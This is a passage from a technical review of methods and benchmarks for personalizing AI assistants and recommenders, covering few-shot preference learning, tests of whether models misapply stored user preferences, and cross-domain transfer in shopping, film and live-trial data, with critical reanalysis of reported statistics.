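The personalized reply had a win rate of 67%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4–76.6%. If all 420 test choices had been independent, the interval would have been about half as wide, from 62.5% to 71.5%. The extra width is consistent with the paper's breakdown of 25 participants, some of whom almost always preferred the personalized reply while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the seven attributes behind the features may not have covered what the indifferent participants cared about.

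The result is good evidence that features learned from simulated users can be useful for real ones, but weaker evidence that each user's individual vector mattered. Some traits, such as confidence or politeness, may appeal to most people, and a revision that added them would have beaten GPT-4o's ordinary answer for almost anyone. A comparison with replies chosen for a different volunteer would have tested whether the improvement came from these traits or from the individual vectors.

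### Learning a starting point that adapts quickly

With three or four answers from a new user, the result of fitting depends heavily on where it starts. Meta-learning therefore trains the starting point itself, so that a short update on little data works well. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply this to user vectors in a method they call Meta Reward Modeling. It has only two base functions, so each user needs two weights. More base functions brought no noticeable gain. Training repeats these steps:

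1. Draw two users, and split each user's comparisons into 10% for adaptation and 90% for checking the result.
2. Give each user a copy of the shared starting weights, and move it one step in the direction that lowers the loss on the 10%.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted weights on the other 90%.
4. Change the shared starting weights and the base functions to make this second loss smaller, taking into account how the starting weights affected the step.

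For a new user, the system carries out only step 2, using all of that user's comparisons. It can take one step or a few.

Step 4 gives more weight to users for whom the adapted model still does badly. Each user's weight is σ((loss − τ)/0.5), where the threshold τ is the median loss of the users in the batch. A user whose loss is 0.5 above the threshold gets a weight of 0.73, and one whose loss is 0.5 below it gets 0.27. This is meant to prevent the majority's tastes from determining the starting point.

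It is unclear from the reported settings how much the weights adapt to a new user. Cai and colleagues use the Adam optimizer in both loops, with a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, and the user's answers determine only the direction of the change. Unless the starting weights are also close to zero, a change of 0.001 affects only the order of replies with nearly equal scores. The ablations, which remove one component at a time, do not include a version that leaves the starting weights unadapted. Some of the method's advantage may therefore come from better shared base functions rather than the new user's answers.

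### Results on real users' comparisons

Bose et al. and Cai et al. both used the original human judgments in PRISM and on Reddit TL;DR summaries, held out half of the users, and averaged the results over 20 random splits. PRISM had about 640 new users, with fewer than four examples each in Bose et al.'s LoRe experiments and about three conversations each in Cai et al.'s experiments. Reddit TL;DR had 20 new users with 50 comparisons each. The two Reddit rows for each paper differ in how many comparisons each training user contributed.

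| Data and paper | Pretrained reward model | One trained model for everyone | LoRe | Meta Reward Modeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Bose and colleagues | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% | – |
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 59.5% | 64.2% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| Reddit (100), Bose and colleagues | 57.3% | 60.0% | 66.2% | – |
| Reddit (100), Cai and colleagues | 62.6% | 67.8% | 68.6% | 69.0% |
| Reddit (150), Bose and colleagues | 57.3% | 64.3% | 66.7% | – |
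| Reddit (150), Cai and colleagues | 62.6% | 68.2% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Results conflict on whether LoRe helps on PRISM. It beat the single model by 10 points in the original experiments but trailed it by 1.1 points in the later ones. A 10-point gain from so few answers is possible. If users were evenly split on a single taste and chose as consistently as the user in the running example, four answers would raise accuracy from 50% to 65%. But real users agree about much of what makes a reply good, which leaves less room for improvement from learning their individual tastes.

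Differences in training cannot explain the whole discrepancy. The first column of the table gives the accuracy of a pretrained reward model that neither team trained on these data, and it also differs, by 2.2 points on PRISM and 5.3 on Reddit. The teams must have used different versions of the model or prepared the data differently. The single model shared by all users was also stronger in the later experiments, which left less room for improvement. Until someone finds the cause, the 71.0% is not a reliable estimate of the accuracy possible with four comparisons.

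The gains from Meta Reward Modeling are small but more consistent, at 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2–1.3 points on Reddit. Cai and colleagues emphasize higher accuracies, 65.2% on PRISM and 69.6–69.8% on Reddit, but these use features from a newer pretrained model. Most of the competing methods use the older model, so the table gives the results with the older features. Noise in real users' answers also limits how accurate any method can be on these data, and that limit is unknown.

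In the ablations on PRISM, the learned starting point seemed to contribute more than the extra weight on difficult users. Accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1% when each user's weights were trained separately, and to 64.5% when all users counted equally. The second drop is about as large as the variation between random splits.

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the tenth of users with the worst results. On PRISM it is 37.9%, which is worse than guessing, but much of this could be due to chance. If every user had a true accuracy of 65% and only ten test comparisons, the worst tenth would still average about 37% by chance. With fewer test comparisons each, the figure would be even lower. Finding the users whom a method serves badly would require many more comparisons per person than PRISM contains.

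Both papers report that LoRe improved steadily as new users gave more answers. Their results for VPL differ: it hardly changed in the LoRe experiments but improved in the later ones. Cai and colleagues found that LoRe needed more examples than VPL to improve noticeably, and that Meta Reward Modeling performed best at every number of examples they tried. This order makes sense if the main difficulty is fitting new weights from very few examples.

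### Putting the answers into the model's input

A language model can also read a user's earlier choices together with the new request. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* uses this approach to infer a reward function. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *FSPO*, use it to write personalized replies directly, without a separate reward model. FSPO stands for few-shot preference optimization, and the model they train is Llama 3.2 3B. Each training step works as follows:

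1. Draw a user from the training data.
2. Put a few of the user's comparisons into the model's input, with a label showing which reply the user preferred in each.
3. Add a request from another of the user's comparisons, and compute the probability that the model would write each of the two replies.
4. Compare these with the probabilities from a frozen reference model. Let h be the log-ratio for the preferred reply minus the log-ratio for the rejected one.
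5. Adjust the model to reduce (h − 1/(2β))², where β is a constant that sets how strongly the model should favour the preferred reply.

The same request can occur with different users' comparisons, so the model has to use those comparisons to decide which reply to favour. After training, its parameters stay fixed, and adapting it to a new user requires only a new input. In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user from the comparisons and then uses it to answer.

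#### Simulated users

Singh and colleagues used language models to generate more than a million comparisons. Their main data set, Roleplay, has 1,500 simulated people who differ in age, gender and location. The short descriptions of these people often did not make clear which reply the person would prefer. In such cases GPT-4o picked a reply at random and added a detail to the description, so that later choices would be consistent with it.

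These additions made the simulated users very consistent. The average entropy of their answers fell from 0.64 nats, about the same as for someone who picks one reply 66% of the time, to 0.13 nats, which corresponds to 97%. A few answers from such a user give much more information than the same number from the user in the running example, who picks the briefer reply 73% of the time.

On held-out users and questions, a judge that knew the user's description compared each method's replies with those of the original Llama model:

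| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original model with the user's comparisons in its input | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| IPO | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description of the user | 90.3% |
| Original model given the user's true description | 90.9% |

IPO is the training objective in step 5, and its row apparently shows the same training without the user's comparisons. If so, more than half of FSPO's lead over the original model comes from general improvement. FSPO's win rate was 65.7% with one comparison, 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. It was therefore no better than IPO with up to four comparisons, which supports this reading. The method needs about eight comparisons before personalization clearly helps, even with users who almost never contradict themselves.

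A smaller data set of film and book reviews tested new combinations of familiar tastes. Each training user had a preference about either tone (positive or negative) or length (concise or verbose). The new users had preferences about both, such as for concise, negative reviews. With eight comparisons, FSPO won 73.6% of the time for these users and 80.4% for the kinds of users it had trained on. The model can thus combine tastes that it learned separately, though it performs somewhat worse on the combinations.

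#### From simulated to real users

Singh and colleagues then used the Roleplay model with 50 people, evenly divided by gender and continent, whom they recruited through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants. Each participant chose between replies in a set of comparisons, and the model used these choices to personalize its answers to new questions. The participant then compared the personalized answer with one from another model. The study used 11 questions, and both questions and answers appeared in random order.

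Participants preferred the FSPO reply to the original model's 68.2% of the time. Against a model trained to imitate the varied replies in the data set, FSPO won 72.3% of the time. A one-sided binomial test gave a p-value of about 6 in a billion for the hypothesis that FSPO was no better than the baseline. The test overstates the certainty because it treats all choices as independent, although each participant made several, but a win rate of 68% is still unlikely to be due to chance.

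The win rate over the original model was about 14 points lower than for simulated users. Some loss is expected, because real people are less consistent and may care about things that the generated descriptions never mention. How much of the remaining advantage comes from personalization is also unclear. Neither of the two comparison models had preference training without personalization, and in the simulation such training alone apparently achieved a 72.4% win rate over the original model. The study shows that a model trained entirely on simulated preferences can write replies that real people like better. Showing that the replies suited the particular person would require a comparison with plain IPO or with replies written for another participant.

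### A new user or a new setting

None of the experiments with PReF, LoRe, Meta Reward Modeling or FSPO tested whether preferences learned from a user's comparisons in one setting carry over to another. PReF's test requests were new, but they came from the same collection as those used to fit the vector. FSPO's human study moved from simulated to real users but kept the same kind of question.

Singh and colleagues come closer to testing transfer to new settings, with a data set in which 550 simulated users want explanations suited to their education. A user can be an expert in computer science and a beginner in biology, so the best level of detail depends on the subject. FSPO won 91.8% of the time against the original model, while the original model with the user's comparisons in its input won 81.4% of the time. But the result combines users whose comparisons included the tested subject with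 users whose comparisons came only from other subjects. An online tutoring benchmark from October 2026 holds out both students and topics, but its students are also simulated.

The running example shows why success with new users is weak evidence of success in new settings. Suppose the system asks the user 15 questions about coding answers. It infers each of the two tastes from the majority of the user's relevant replies and guesses if there is no majority. The table gives its expected accuracy, which cannot exceed 73% because the user's choices are noisy.

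| Questions asked about coding answers | New coding pairs | Letters, same tastes | Letters, formality taste reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual proportions (90% brevity, 10% formality) | 70% | 60% | 44% |
| Even split (8 brevity, 7 formality) | 69% | 69% | 35% |

A test on coding answers would give nearly the same result for the even split and the usual proportions, and it would not show whether the user's tastes change in letters. If they stay the same, an even split removes the loss from moving to letters. PReF's questions may have the same advantage, because they concentrate on whatever the earlier answers left uncertain. But if the user wants formality in letters, the even split does more harm than the usual proportions, because the system has more reliably learned a taste that is wrong for letters.

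Researchers could test transfer directly with existing data. The 40 Reddit annotators each judged several thousand pairs of summaries, so researchers could fit an annotator's vector on posts about one subject and use it on posts about another. They could compare its accuracy with that of a single model for everyone, another annotator's vector, and a vector fitted to a few comparisons on the second subject. If the annotator's own vector were more accurate than the other annotator's, some individual preferences would have transferred. This would still be a smaller change than moving from code to letters, because every comparison would be between two summaries of a Reddit post.

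## Tests of assistants that carry a preference into a new context

Tests of assistants with memory keep the same user and change the circumstances, unlike the experiments with new users, which kept the setting the same. The assistant receives a new request along with a preference written as a plain sentence, such as a note from earlier chats. Researchers then check whether the assistant applies the preference where it fits and ignores it where it doesn't.

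*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) builds each test from two situations. In one test, an invented user who thinks food is only worth ordering if it is mouth-numbingly hot asks what to order at a noodle place. The stored preference, the request and the four candidate replies are the same in both situations, but in the first the user is eating alone, and in the second the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. Sichuan hot pot with extra chilies suits the first situation, and mild beef noodle soup suits the second.

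The companion is part of the hidden context c in the earlier formula. If the record omits the companion, the same choice between hot pot and mild soup gets opposite answers, so the shift is conditional. Here the assistant receives a description of the situation, which makes the shift covariate, so the test shows whether the assistant uses that description. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked the reply that follows the preference in 71% of the situations where the preference fitted and 15% of those where it didn't. When Lu and colleagues deleted the situation from the input, it picked that reply in 84% and 83% of cases, respectively.

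### Tone and style in formal letters

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tests preferences about how an assistant writes. It combines ten invented users with 39 formal writing tasks, such as a letter to a court clerk or a tax office. Each user's memory holds about 152 items, five of which are preferences about role, style, tone, markers such as emojis, and nickname. On average, 1.7 of the five suit a given task and 3.3 do not. For example, a letter to a tax office might use the bold type a user likes but not the jokes.

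The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that appear in the letters, and the appropriate-application rate is the share of suitable ones that do. An assistant that applied every preference would score 100% on both.

| Model | Misapplication | Appropriate application |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 74.3% | 87.4% |
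| Qwen3 32B | 68.2% | 81.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.3% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.0% | 68.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.5% | 49.8% |

All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting does not explain the errors.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that models which follow preferences more strongly also over-apply them more, but their comparison of ten models is weak evidence for this. The correlation between the rate at which models apply suitable preferences and the rate at which they misapply preferences is 0.49, and it falls to 0.07 without Mistral 7B, a small model that applies few preferences of any kind. Six models apply 86–89% of the suitable preferences, yet their misapplication rates range from 41% to 86%. Changes within a single model are better evidence. In both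 model families where the researchers could switch step-by-step reasoning on or off, turning it on raised both rates.

The wording of the prompt had a much larger effect. The default prompt tells the assistant to take stored memories into account when it responds. Yoon and colleagues added two sentences telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress the others. Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate fell from 86.5% to 12.8%, while its appropriate-application rate fell by only 3.8 points. The misapplication rate fell to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 21.5% for GPT-5.2 and 40.7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini could therefore tell most suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, and much of its default error came from not being told to do so. Reasoning also became an advantage with the extra sentences. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B misapplied fewer preferences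 than the ordinary version and applied more of the suitable ones.

### Choosing a suitable reply and writing one

PairPref tests newer models on preferences about content, such as food, films and activities. It has 1,227 pairs of situations, built around 45 preferences. In the multiple-choice version, one reply follows the preference, one departs from it and says so, one departs from it without comment, and one is off topic. A model succeeds on a pair if it picks the reply that follows the preference in the situation where that fits, and either departing reply in the situation where it doesn't. Random guessing would succeed on 12.5% of pairs.

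In the writing version, the model gets no candidates. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judges whether each answer uses the preference and whether it suits the situation.

| Model | Success when choosing | Preference used in both written answers | Success when writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
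| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

The two success rates are not directly comparable, because the versions have different scoring rules and the writing results exclude pairs with answers that hedge between two options. Comparing results on the same pairs is more informative. Among the pairs with usable written answers, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both situations on 719. It also used the preference in both written answers on 641 of these (89%). The figure for the other models was between 72% and 92%.

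Some of the failures are debatable. One user drinks only hand-poured single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the house drip coffee from the four replies, but when it wrote its own reply, it advised the user to skip the urn, spend the credit on food and get coffee somewhere else later. The judge scored that advice as a failure, although many people with that taste might be glad of it.

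The multiple-choice scores probably overstate how well models weigh a preference against a situation. With the memories, five models chose the preference-following reply 54 to 58 points more often where it fitted than where it didn't. With the memories removed, the gap was still 28 to 37 points, so more than half of the original gap can come from the situations and replies alone.

A stricter prompt, which told models that a true preference may still not apply, helped less than the extra sentences had in BenchPreS. It reduced the share of pairs where GPT-6 Astra used the preference in both written answers from 71% to 54%, but the other four models with results stayed between 72% and 86%. The prompt may have helped less because an assistant can leave a joke out of a letter, but has to replace an unsuitable dish with a better suggestion.

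### Deciding and writing in the same response

In *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) divide the task into three stages to find where models fail: knowing whether a preference applies, deciding to apply or suppress it, and writing an answer that follows the decision. They tested four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on BenchPreS and on RPEval, another benchmark that labels which preferences suit a request.

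For the first stage, they trained a simple linear classifier to predict the correct label from a model's internal activations. The classifier worked almost as well when the model was preparing to write an answer as when it only had to decide. The activations still contained the label information, so the failure had to come later.

They then compared prompts that ask only for decisions, only for an answer, or for decisions followed by an answer. Leakage is a judge's score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the answer reflects preferences it should not. The last column shows results for a remedy in which the model makes its decisions in a separate call and the researchers insert them into the writing prompt. All figures are for BenchPreS.

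| Model | Unsuitable preferences labelled correctly, deciding only | The same, deciding then writing | Leakage, writing only | Leakage, deciding then writing | Leakage, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 84% | 19% | 9.3 | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 79% | 66% | 9.0 | 6.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91% | 77% | 9.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99% | 90% | 9.4 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

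When the models decided first and then wrote, answers that followed a wrong decision outnumbered answers that ignored a right one in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set. Jang and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in the decision and appears once the model also has to write.

To measure this effect, they computed a score for each preference before the model wrote anything:

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress).

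Telling the model that it would have to answer the user afterwards raised s by 1.3 to 5.2 on BenchPreS and by 0.3 to 1.4 on RPEval. For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, the increase was 2.44, enough to raise the probability of applying a preference from 27% to 81%. Asking the model to print a fixed phrase instead had almost no effect or lowered s.

The models' ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones changed little, and Jang and colleagues attribute the errors to a bias towards applying preferences. But their margin for "no change" was generous enough to include a drop of 0.12 in the 8B model's ranking accuracy on one data set, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Ranking accuracy fell in nine of the twelve combinations, so a small loss of ability may also contribute to the errors.

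A simple correction for the bias is to estimate the average increase in s on a fifth of the data and subtract it from every score. On BenchPreS, this raised the share of unsuitable preferences that the 8B model labelled correctly from 15% to 71%. But on the version of RPEval that states preferences explicitly, it reduced leakage by at most 0.4 points. Separate calls also helped less on RPEval, and in three of eight cases they led to more leakage than a single call. The models judge RPEval's unsuitable preferences less accurately even when they only have to decide, and a separate call passes those mistakes on.

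The prompt forces the model to state a decision, which assistants do not normally do, and leakage was worst when the models wrote without stating one. The study shows that a request for an answer distorts a stated decision, but it is an inference that the same bias causes the errors in ordinary writing.

### Inferring the preference from earlier sessions

These tests usually state the preference in the model's input. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead requires the model to infer it from eight earlier conversations. In the paper's example, a researcher wants a paper to emphasize classical methods when writing with Dr. Chen and computational methods when writing with Dr. Park. The researcher never states this as a rule, but complains about drafts until the assistant gets them right. When a new request mentions Dr. Chen, the model has to find the earlier conversations about work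 with Dr. Chen and infer what the researcher will want.

The 756 cases are divided equally into three types. In consistent cases, at least one earlier session has the same context and the same preference. Contrastive cases add a session in which a different context goes with the opposite preference, so pooling the sessions would mix conflicting preferences. In changing cases, the user previously held the opposite preference in the same context, so the model has to rely on the more recent sessions as well as match the context.

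Kim and colleagues break each preference into a checklist of about three requirements. Precision is the share of the model's inferred requirements that are correct, and recall is the share of the true requirements that it found. A model that lists four requirements and gets two of the three true ones has a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%. None of the ten models tested exceeded 50% precision or 65% recall. They included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so the scores are out of date. Scores for inferring the preference and for writing a reply that satisfied it correlated at 0.76, which suggests that much of the difficulty is in inferring the preference.

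### Retrieving preferences by topic

Yu, Xing and Xue (2026), in *EXACT*, propose a remedy that keeps a user's tastes separate by topic. Their method describes tastes with 42 attributes, such as "formal", "concise" and "empathetic", and does not retrain the language model. It works as follows:

1. Take one of the user's past comparisons, with its request x, preferred reply and rejected reply.
2. Find the attribute that, when added to the request, most increases log P(preferred reply) − log P(rejected reply) under the language model.
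3. Add two more attributes in the same way, and store all three with the request.
4. When a new request arrives, find the most similar stored request by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
5. Add that request's three attributes to the new one and generate the reply.

Choosing three attributes one at a time takes 123 trials per comparison (42 + 41 + 40), while testing every set of three would take 11,480.

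The user in the earlier example dislikes formality in code and likes it just as much in letters. If half of the stored comparisons come from each topic, the more formal reply wins 50% of the time in the pooled data, as if the user had no preference about formality. Separating the topics recovers both preferences, but copying a single past comparison is a noisy way to do this. A choice about formality matches the user's usual preference on that topic 73% of the time, so a prediction copied from one earlier choice on the same topic is right only 0.73² + 0.27² = 61% of the time. If the user had the same preference on both topics, pooling would do better, at close to 73%.

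Yu and colleagues support retrieval with a theorem about topics. It represents each request as its topic's center plus random variation of size σ, and assumes that any two centers are at least a distance r apart, with r much larger than σ. Each topic also needs at least

C × (σ²/r²) × (d + log(k/δ))

past requests, where k is the number of topics, d the length of the embedding, δ the allowed probability of failure and C a constant. Retrieval then identifies the right topic with probability at least 1 − δ, and its error shrinks as the topic's data grow. The error from pooling does not shrink to zero. With two equally common topics at distance r, the pooled center lies r/2 from each of them, however many requests there are.

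This theorem shows that an algorithm can tell requests for code from requests for letters if their embeddings are far enough apart, but not that a user's taste is constant within each topic or differs between topics. It also applies to a method that averages all requests on a topic, whereas EXACT copies the attributes of one request. Finally, it requires past requests on every topic. A user who has only asked for code and now wants a letter gets attributes from a coding request.

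The experiments use real people's choices from PRISM and Reddit TL;DR. The baseline puts the user's past comparisons into the model's input. The table shows how often each method scored the preferred reply higher.

| Model | PRISM, baseline | PRISM, EXACT | Reddit, baseline | Reddit, EXACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.2% | 66.6% | 57.5% | 65.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.3% | 65.9% | 63.6% | 66.0% |
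| Qwen 2.5 7B | 54.8% | 66.4% | 54.0% | 60.3% |

The gain is 7 to 12 points on PRISM and 2 to 8 on Reddit. Yu and colleagues also report that, on all three models, retrieval beat a version with one fixed set of attributes per user, the comparison that isolates the effect of topic.

The PRISM figures are less certain than they look. Each of the three runs had ten users with about four test comparisons each. With 40 comparisons, chance would make the accuracy vary by about 7 points between runs, yet the reported standard deviations for EXACT are between 0.15 and 0.98. PRISM also contains several comparisons for some requests, and the researchers split the data by comparison, so the same request could appear in both the stored and test data. In those cases, retrieval is easy and the context is not new.

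Topic similarity is also an unreliable guide to whether a preference applies. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) asks questions that seem related to a user's interests but do not call for personalization. Without memory, GPT-4o mini scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding unnecessary personal references. With a memory system called MemU, it scored 37.4, although the memories MemU retrieved were very similar in meaning to the questions. PairPref is even harder for retrieval because the request is worded the same way in both situations, so a search based on the request alone would return the same attributes whether or not somebody was sharing the bowl.

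### Who set the correct answers

| Test | Source of the correct answers | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| BenchPreS | Three of the paper's authors | Only unanimous labels kept |
| PairPref | GPT-5.5, which wrote the situations and replies | Two annotators, on 200 partly revised pairs |
| Jang and colleagues | Labels from BenchPreS and RPEval | None beyond the original labels |
| CUPID | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which invented the users and their preferences | Annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preferences |
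| EXACT | Real annotators' own choices | Not needed |

BenchPreS includes only the 94.3% of candidate preferences on which its authors agreed. It also leaves out tasks on which people might reasonably differ, such as negotiating with a former partner. Its misapplication rates therefore apply to clear-cut cases, such as a joke to a court clerk, that few readers would defend.

PairPref's answer labels are less reliable. Lu and colleagues revised situations in 107 of the 200 sampled pairs before the annotators saw them. Both annotators agreed with the original labels on 180 pairs and with the opposite labels on 16, all 16 of which had been revised. They both accepted the preference-following reply in only 78.5% of the situations where it was supposed to fit. Seven of the eight models chose that reply in 71–77% of such situations and the eighth in 79%, so poor replies may explain part of the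 models' shortfall from 100%. The largest failures depend on automatic scoring of written answers, which no human checked.

EXACT is the only one of these tests that uses choices made by the people whose preferences it predicts, but its examples are weak evidence that individual tastes change with the topic. Yu and colleagues point to a user who preferred a step-by-step reply about lasagne and a flowing one about exam preparation. Even someone with a constant taste who follows it 73% of the time would make conflicting choices in 39% of such pairs.

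Which assistant is better depends partly on how often real preferences change with context. In BenchPreS, the right choice is to withhold a preference in 66% of cases. GPT-5.2 makes the wrong choice in 31% of all cases, and an assistant that always applied every preference would be wrong in 66%. If only 10% of everyday cases called for withholding, GPT-5.2 would be wrong in about 15% and the assistant that always applied preferences in 10%. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, GPT-5.2 is better only when more than about 18% of cases call for withholding, although a joke in a letter to a court probably does more harm than a missing nickname. The tests cannot show how often everyday cases call for withholding, because their designers chose how often the context should override the preference.

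## Purchase records and live trials in recommender systems

Shops and streaming services have records of what the same people chose in different settings. These records could show how often real preferences carry over, although prices, stock and need also affect what people buy.

### The same shoppers in different product categories

Kang and Lee (2026), in *Multi-TAP*, used Amazon reviews as a stand-in for purchases. They asked whether people who buy expensive products in one category also do so in another. Their measure works as follows:

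1. Divide the products in each category into thirds by price, numbered from 1 (cheap) to 3 (expensive).
2. Average the numbers of the products that a user bought in the category.
3. Label the user low, medium or high, using cut-offs based on thirds.
4. Take the users who bought in both categories and have the high label in the first. The preservation ratio is the share of them who also have the high label in the second.

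Ranking prices within each category is necessary because a cheap computer costs more than an expensive cable. For some pairs of electronics categories, such as car equipment and GPS devices, the ratio for high-price buyers was only about 31%. Kang and Lee conclude that shoppers' tendencies carry over only weakly, even within one department of a shop.

The 31% ratio has to be judged against chance. If spending in one category were unrelated to spending in the other, the ratio would equal the share of all these users labeled high in the second category. With equal thirds, that share is 33%, so a ratio of 31% would mean that the tendency did not carry over at all, and a ratio of 40% elsewhere would be only slightly better than chance.

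However, the paper does not report how many users have each label, and its definition leaves the cut-offs unclear, describing them as prices although a user's score is an average between 1 and 3. If the cut-offs were 1.67 and 2.33, someone who bought ten products at random would get the high label only 9% of the time, and 31% would be a sign of strong consistency. If fewer users had the low label than the high label, chance could also explain why low-price buyers often had lower ratios than high-price buyers.

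Small numbers of purchases also reduce the ratio. Users in the paper's main experiments have about 25 electronics reviews each, spread over many categories, so some labels probably depend on one or two products. Suppose every user has a favourite price level, chooses it 60% of the time in every category, and chooses each of the other two levels 20% of the time. If the three levels are equally popular and each user buys one product per category, the ratio is

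0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44%.

Perfectly constant tastes would therefore raise the ratio only from 33% to 44%. Even a chance-level ratio would not show that tastes had changed, since the same person may need a powerful computer for work but only a basic GPS device.

A more direct test is whether purchases in one department (the source) help predict purchases in another (the target). Kang and Lee trained recommenders on data from before 2019 and tested them on later data. The table shows hit rates, which measure how often the top five recommendations included a product the user went on to buy. LightGCN uses only target data. PPA was the best of the five earlier transfer methods in every row. Multi-TAP has a language model describe each user's habits in both departments, then adds the source information that best matches the target description.

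| Source and target | LightGCN | PPA | Multi-TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronics to home | 1.77% | 3.06% | 3.23% |
| Home to electronics | 2.21% | 1.79% | 2.44% |
| Sports to clothing | 1.66% | 3.36% | 4.09% |
| Clothing to sports | 2.20% | 2.25% | 2.08% |
| Home to toys | 0.96% | 1.35% | 1.56% |
| Toys to home | 1.75% | 2.98% | 3.11% |

Source data helped in most transfer directions. But when home products were the source and electronics the target, all five earlier transfer methods did worse than LightGCN, which used no source data. Multi-TAP's largest reported improvement, 36%, is in this direction and is relative to PPA. Its improvement over LightGCN is 10%, or 0.23 points, which is smaller than the reported variation between runs (0.38). Part of that gain may also come from the language model's descriptions of target purchases, which LightGCN did not have.

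### Borrowing from another age group

Source data can also come from other people. In *Measure Domain's Gap*, Wen, Luo and colleagues (2025) divided the 6,040 users of MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, into young, middle-aged and older groups. They trained two existing models, STAR and M2M, on different combinations of groups and measured how well each model predicted each group's tastes. Adding older users' data made predictions for young users worse, which is an example of negative transfer.

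The effect depended on the direction of transfer. In M2M, young users' data improved predictions for older users, while in STAR the same data made those predictions worse. A developer therefore can't tell from the result in one direction whether transfer will work in the other, or assume that data that helps one model will help another.

Wen and colleagues attribute the harm to differences in taste between teenagers and older adults. That alone does not explain the asymmetry, but the amount of data on each kind of film could. Suppose the two groups like comedies equally, and their weights on westerns differ by 0.5. The older users have made 900 comparisons about westerns and 100 about comedies, and the young users the reverse. With the earlier approximation that n comparisons give a variance of 4/n, a model that pools all the data has these average squared errors, weighted by how often each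 group chooses between films of each kind:

| Group | Own data only | Both groups' data |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.008 | 0.024 |
| Older | 0.008 | 0.006 |

The pooled weight on westerns comes mostly from older users, so it is wrong for young users. Older users lose little on westerns and gain a better estimate for comedies. Negative transfer can therefore occur in only one group, even though the difference in taste is the same for both.

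Wen and colleagues' remedy lets each group use only the sources that improve its predictions on validation data. On MovieLens, it raised one model's overall AUC from 0.808 to 0.815, where guessing gives 0.5. The remedy also changes other parts of the model, but the result suggests that unsuitable sources did little harm in absolute terms. Wen and colleagues nevertheless treat an improvement of 0.001 as commercially important.

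### Three companies' live trials

Random assignment makes live trials easier to interpret than past records. An early example is *Recommending Podcasts for Cold-Start Users Based on Music Listening and Taste* (Nazari, Charbuillet and colleagues, 2020), which recommended podcasts to Spotify users who had never played one on the service. *Bridging Short Videos and Live Streams* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recommended live streams to users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, based on the short videos they had watched. *OptiCover* (Guy, Uguroglu and colleagues, 2026) used clicks on Airbnb's home page to learn which photos of a property attract guests, then chose cover photos for search accordingly.

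| Trial | Control group | Duration and size | Change relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Podcasts popular with people of the user's country, age and gender | 1 week, 800,000 users | Minutes played: nearly +50%; shows followed: over +50% |
| Kuaishou | Probably the existing system | 1 week | Clicks: +0.34%; stream visits: +0.28%; follows: +0.83% |
| Kuaishou Lite | Probably the existing system | 1 week | Clicks: +0.13%; stream visits: +0.22%; follows: +0.93% |
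| Airbnb home page | Host's own cover photo | 3 weeks, about 10 million visitors | Clicks: +1.5% (1.3 to 1.8) |
| Airbnb search, same photo for every search | Host's own cover photo | 2 weeks, about 10 million visitors | Clicks: +0.32% (0.16 to 0.48); visitors who book: +0.075% (−0.14 to 0.29) |
| Airbnb search, photo matched to the search filter | Host's own cover photo | 6 weeks, about 1 million visitors | Clicks: +0.14% (−0.24 to 0.52); visitors who book: +0.35% (0.01 to 0.69) |

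The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Zhang and colleagues call their results significant but give no intervals, and they do not describe the control group. They added the new recommendations to a working system as an extra source of candidates, so the control group probably used that system without the extra source.

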